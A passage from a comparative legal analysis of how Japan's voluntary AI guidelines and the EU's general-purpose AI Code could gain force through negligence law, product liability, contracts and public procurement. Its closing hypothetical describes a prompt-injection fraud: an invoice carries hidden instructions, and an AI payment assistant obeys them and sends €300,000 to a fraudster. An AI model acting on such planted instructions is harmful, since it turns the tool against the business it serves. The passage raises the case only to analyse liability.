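The amendment would therefore change nothing for a small developer whose chatbot gives biased advice about job applicants, or for OpenAI if ChatGPT gave the same advice, although OpenAI would probably have binding duties on cyberattacks. The Japanese Guideline, the AI Guidelines for Business and the intellectual property code would all stay voluntary on subjects the amendment does not cover.

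The disputes over Grok and Sora 2 would also largely fall outside the new duties, because they concerned sexualised images and anime characters. Yet deepfakes and copyright were the main examples in the governing party's April proposal. For such cases, Article 16 would still be the only provision available under the AI Promotion Act.

It is unclear whether the technical guidelines would be a new text or an addition to the Japanese Guideline. A separate text would be easier to understand, because companies would not have to work out paragraph by paragraph which rules they could decline to follow.

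The voluntary texts might also gain some indirect influence. While preparing the Japanese Guideline, Japan's Cabinet Office expected AISI to evaluate models using that text and the AI Guidelines for Business. If AISI still did so in its expanded role, a poor result could lead officials to look more closely at a provider. However, the government could order the provider to make changes only if the provider had breached the statutory duty.

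### The case for caution

Companies and panel members who urged caution mostly wanted narrow rules. One member warned against using the AI Promotion Act to address every risk when privacy law or industry-specific laws could deal with some of them. Another concern was that companies would become too cautious if they could not tell whether the rules covered them. The outline partly addresses the first concern but does not resolve the second, because it has no thresholds yet.

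Google advised against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that companies must fulfil before releasing a model. It wanted any incident reporting to fit existing rules on cyber incidents and to cover cases such as AI having caused serious damage in Japan. This would keep the number of reports low, but a report after the damage would come far too late, especially for biological weapons. The outline includes concrete risks, which better suits the dangers that prompted it.

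Anthropic supported binding rules and wanted them to include incident reports and a risk report every six months. It asked that one evaluation and one report count in several countries, and proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards the legal duty in Japan. Shared reports would save developers work, and the Japanese government would probably lose little as long as it could still ask its own follow-up questions. The working group accepted the general point and wrote that Japan should align its rules with those abroad and avoid duplicate reports.

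The hardest objection to answer is that a provider with no office or assets in Japan may be able to ignore both an order and a fine. If so, applying the law to foreign services would not resolve SB Intuitions' worry, which panel members shared, about the burden on Japanese companies. The EU partly addresses this problem by requiring providers to appoint a local representative and by empowering the Commission to restrict a model. Press accounts of the Japanese outline mention neither measure.

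## Can either instrument count in court, in contracts or in public purchasing?

Both the Code and Japan's guidelines can gain legal effect through other law. A court can use them as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, a customer can write them into a contract, and a public buyer can ask for compliance with them when choosing a supplier. Only a contract obliges a developer to follow the text itself. The general rules on negligence, contracts and product liability are settled, but claims about how courts will apply them to these texts are mostly predictions.

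### Negligence under Japan's Civil Code

Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code requires anyone who intentionally or negligently infringes another person's rights or legally protected interests to pay for the damage, according to Legal 500's *Japan Artificial Intelligence* (2025). To win a negligence claim against a developer, a claimant must prove negligence, an infringement, damage, and a causal link. A developer is negligent if it could have foreseen the harm but did not take the steps a reasonable company in its position would have taken to avoid it.

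In August 2025, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) told a new study group that it was unclear how the AI Guidelines for Business related to liability, and that it feared companies would neglect the guidelines as a result (経済産業省, *第1回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 事務局説明資料*, 2025). The group, chaired by Tadashi Otsuka of Waseda University, responded in April 2026 with METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026).

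According to the guidance, neither following nor ignoring the AI Guidelines for Business decides by itself whether a company was negligent, but following them helps the defence. If a developer analysed its risks as the guidelines recommend and an unusual danger still emerged, the analysis supports a finding that the developer could not have foreseen the harm. If the developer took reasonable measures against the risks it expected, it is less likely to have breached its duty to avoid harm.

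A claimant can also use the guidelines, though less easily. They can help show that developers knew about a danger and had practical ways to reduce it. But not every company is expected to take every measure, so the developer can reply that it dealt with the danger differently. The same reasoning should apply to the Japanese Guideline, but its requests are more general and would usually prove less.

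In one of METI's hypothetical cases, a lawyer relies on a chatbot that invents court rulings, and the client loses the case. METI expects the lawyer to be liable, because a careful lawyer would have checked the rulings. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model probably would not be liable, as long as it clearly explained the model's limits to the company that built the chatbot. Developers have to do more when their AI replaces human judgement, as with a system that inspects goods by X-ray with little human review.

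A court might go further and presume negligence when a developer ignores the guidelines. Japan's Supreme Court did something similar in a 1996 medical case, holding that if a doctor disregards the precautions in a drug's package insert and an accident results, the court presumes negligence unless the doctor had a good reason. METI treats such presumptions as exceptional and warns against simply transferring them to AI. The comparison is also weak because a package insert gives specific instructions for one drug, while the guidelines mostly give aims and examples.

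Claimants may struggle to get evidence because the developer holds most of it. A court can order the developer to produce documents, and if the developer refuses, the court may accept the claimant's account of what they contain. However, the developer can object that the documents contain trade secrets. A developer that followed the guidelines will probably have written risk assessments, which could help either side.

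METI's guidance does not bind the courts. METI wrote it partly because there were too few judgments on AI to show how courts would decide.

### Directors' duties in Japan

Directors of a Japanese company must manage it with due care. If they do not, the company can sue them for its losses, and shareholders can sue on its behalf. The law firm Clifford Chance expects that implementing the Japanese Guideline would count in directors' favour after an AI incident, but it cites no case to support this.

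The prediction is plausible. If a developer had to pay large claims over its image model, directors who had set up the Guideline's risk processes could use them to show that they took the danger seriously, while directors who had never discussed the risks would need other evidence. But ignoring the Guideline would not in itself breach their duty, and a board that had carefully chosen another framework, such as the EU Code, should be equally well placed.

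### Privacy and copyright law bind developers in any case

Japan's data protection law applies to developers whether or not they follow any guideline. The Diet passed a bill to amend the law on 10 July 2026, as reported in Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026), and the government promulgated the amendment on 17 July. The amendment's new surcharge will take effect by 17 July 2028.

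According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the regulator can impose the surcharge only if all of these conditions are met:

- The company committed one of the specified violations, such as certain kinds of improper use of personal information.
- It received money or something else of value for the violation, or for stopping it.
- It failed to take reasonable care to prevent the violation.
- The harm to people's rights and interests is significant.
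- The violation affects more than 1,000 people.

If a developer unlawfully sold personal data for ¥30 million, the surcharge would be about that much. If the developer instead trained a model on improperly acquired data, it is less clear whether subscription income would count toward the surcharge.

The voluntary guidelines might affect whether a company meets the condition on reasonable care. An inadequate compliance system could count against a company, so a developer might cite the governance processes it adopted under the Japanese Guideline as evidence of reasonable care. The regulator has not yet explained what reasonable care means.

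The amendment also loosens some rules, for example by letting companies share personal data without consent for AI training if the risk to individuals is low and the companies meet transparency requirements. The legal scholar Katsuya Uga, interviewed before the bill passed in BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), welcomed making it easier for the regulator to issue orders. In 20 years the regulator had issued only one emergency order, meaning one without a prior recommendation. Uga saw no need to keep recommendations as the normal first step, and the same criticism could apply to the planned AI amendment.

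Japan's Copyright Act generally allows developers to copy works for AI training, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. If a developer goes beyond what the Act allows, the owner can seek an injunction and damages. Answering rightsholders' questions politely, as the Japanese Guideline recommends, is not a defense.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not negligent. It covers software, whereas Japan's Product Liability Act covers software only when it is part of a physical product. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 (older copies give "after 9 December", which the EU corrected in May 2026). Claimants will sue in national courts under the national laws that implement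 the directive.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A company therefore cannot recover its own lost profits or damaged equipment, though it can take over an injured person's claim, for example if it is the insurer that compensated them.

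The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, but under Article 10(2)(b) the court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product does not comply with "mandatory product safety requirements" intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption.

The Code is not mandatory, so ignoring it cannot trigger the presumption. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act are mandatory, but whether they are product safety requirements is an open question.

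Article 53's rules on copyright and training-content summaries do not protect people from injury. Its duty to give information to companies that build on a model comes closer, because a company that does not know a model's limits might build something dangerous with it.

Article 55 is a better candidate, since it requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and protect their models against attack. Two difficulties remain. First, the article mostly imposes duties on the provider, while the presumption concerns a product that does not comply. A late incident report, for example, does not make the model unsafe. Second, Article 55 is aimed at large-scale harm. A patient injured when criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers could argue that the article was meant to prevent this kind of danger. Someone harmed by following a chatbot's wrong advice about a dose of medicine would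 have a much weaker argument.

On the best reading, the duties on risk mitigation and cybersecurity could support a presumption in some cases, but most of the other duties could not. A national court will have to decide this first, and may ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the two laws.

Claimants may not need to win this argument, because courts must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence the court has required, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants need only show that a defect is likely. These rules could help someone injured by an AI more than Article 55 does.

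### Would following the Code protect a developer?

Following the Code would give a developer only limited protection under the EU's Product Liability Directive. A developer cannot escape liability by showing that it took care, because liability does not depend on negligence. The directive exempts a manufacturer if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but the Code's measures are voluntary.

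Still, a signatory could use the Code as evidence that it complied with Article 55, which would make the presumption harder to establish. Its model evaluations might also support the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard for this defence is objective, so the signatory would have to show more than that its own evaluations had found nothing.

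The Code could also help claimants. A claimant who has presented a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, which might include the safety documents that a signatory wrote for the AI Office. If one of those documents described the danger that later injured the claimant, the developer would have to explain why it released the model anyway. The court can protect trade secrets while allowing the claimant to use the documents.

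### Fault claims and complaints in the EU

The directive leaves national rules on contracts and negligence in place, so a company can still sue under them. The requirements differ between countries. In Germany, for example, section 823(2) of the Civil Code makes a person liable for culpably breaching a law intended to protect others. A company suing under that section would have to persuade the court that Article 53 or 55 was meant to protect businesses like it, not only the general public. The Code could serve as evidence of what precautions were feasible, much like the guidelines in Japan.

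Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the AI Act?* describes the Act's rights as limited compared with those under other EU laws, such as the GDPR. The GDPR expressly gives people a right to compensation for breaches, and the AI Act has no equivalent.

The Act lets "downstream providers", such as a bank that has built its own assistant on another company's model, complain to the Commission. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the provider to identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. A business that only subscribes to a finished chatbot would normally not qualify.

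Under Article 89, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, so a broken commitment under the Code is not enough. The company would have to argue, for instance, that the provider left out information that Article 53 requires, and could cite the Code's documentation form in support. The complaint might lead to an investigation or a fine, but the company would not receive any of the money.

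### Writing the texts into a contract

A customer can avoid many of these difficulties if the developer promises in a contract to follow the Code or the Japanese guidelines. Under ordinary contract law in both the EU and Japan, breaking that promise is a breach of contract even if the developer has not broken any AI law.

A contract clause such as "The supplier is a signatory of the Code" is a weak promise, because a signatory can break its commitments or withdraw. A stronger contract would name the measures the developer must carry out, require the developer to continue them if it leaves the Code, and give the customer a right to see evidence. Without that right, the customer may be unable to tell whether the developer has kept its promise, since many of the Code's documents go only to the AI Office. A contract based on the Japanese Guideline would also have to define terms such as "appropriate"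 safety measures.

METI's guidance suggests that business customers in Japan should benefit, if someone later sues them, from having checked whether a developer has a certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001 and whether its AI suits the intended use. The lawyer Watanabe expects business partners to consult the government's list of companies that accept the intellectual property code.

But many customers have little power to negotiate. A member of METI's study group observed that contracts for AI services usually limit the supplier's liability to intentional wrongdoing and gross negligence. A supplier's promise to follow a guideline is much less useful to the customer if the same contract rules out damages for breaking that promise.

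### Public buyers

Japan's government has already brought the Japanese Guideline into its purchasing rules. On 12 June 2026, it approved version 2.0 of the Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026). The document's revision history records that officials added material based on the Japanese Guideline. Despite its title, the document classifies its contents as rules that ministries must follow when they build and manage government computer systems. The rules took effect on 1 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines for procurement and utilisation of generative AI* (2026).

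The rules bind ministries rather than developers. According to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines*, each ministry's chief AI officer must assess a project's risks and report projects likely to be high-risk to an advisory board, along with plans for mitigation and quality assurance. The March 2026 revision plan also covers two check sheets, one for procurement and one for contracts. A supplier becomes legally bound by a requirement when a ministry puts it into the supplier's contract, and a developer that does not want government business can ignore the rules.

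This kind of pressure is compatible with the Japanese Guideline being voluntary. Officials are not allowed to punish a company for declining administrative guidance, but a buyer can set conditions for what it buys. That distinction would be harder to defend if a ministry excluded a developer for declining a request unrelated to the product.

In the EU, a public buyer could likewise ask for measures from the Code. EU procurement law requires technical specifications to be proportionate and linked to the purchase. A city buying an AI assistant for its staff could therefore ask for evidence of the security testing described in the Code, "or equivalent". Accepting bids only from signatories would be riskier. The AI Act allows providers to comply by other means, so an excluded company could argue that the condition was disproportionate.

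### One loss under both systems

Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses a developer's model to build an assistant that pays invoices. A fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, and the assistant transfers €300,000 to the fraudster. The developer had never tested the model against this well-known form of attack or warned its customers about it. It had ignored both sets of guidelines in Japan, and in the EU it had rejected the Code and taken no comparable measures.

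| Route | In Japan | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Prove that the developer broke a term and caused the loss; the guidelines count if a term refers to them | The same, with the Code in place of the guidelines |
| Negligence or other fault | Prove negligence, infringement, damage and causation; the guidelines are evidence of what a careful developer would do | Prove what national law requires; the Code is evidence, and a breach of Article 53 or 55 may count as fault |
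| Product liability | Not available, because the model is software | Not available, because the claimant is a company |
| Complaint | No special procedure in the AI Promotion Act | Possible under Article 89(2), but without compensation |

The contract would probably decide the case in both places. METI's guidance mostly concerns harm to third parties and leaves a business user's own loss to its contract with the developer. If that contract limits liability to gross negligence, the wholesaler might argue that failing to test for a well-known attack was grossly negligent. The guidelines or the Code could support this argument by showing that such testing was commonly recommended.

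In a Japanese negligence claim, the wholesaler would have to persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have tested the model or at least warned customers. The developer would ask why the wholesaler let an assistant make large payments without human approval. If the court thought a person should have checked the payments, it might reject the claim or reduce the damages.

In the EU, the wholesaler could also point to the binding duty in Article 53 to inform companies that build on a model about its limits. If the missing warning breached that duty, the wholesaler would not need the Code to show that the developer had done something wrong. It would still have to show that national law gives it damages for the breach and that a warning would have prevented the loss, perhaps by leading the wholesaler to require approval for payments above €5,000.

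The outcome could be very different if the victim were a private person. If a consumer were injured by following dangerous heater repair instructions from an assistant built on the same model, they could claim under the EU's product liability rules without proving negligence, and no contract term could exclude those rules. In Japan, the consumer would have to prove negligence unless the AI was built into a physical product, such as the heater.
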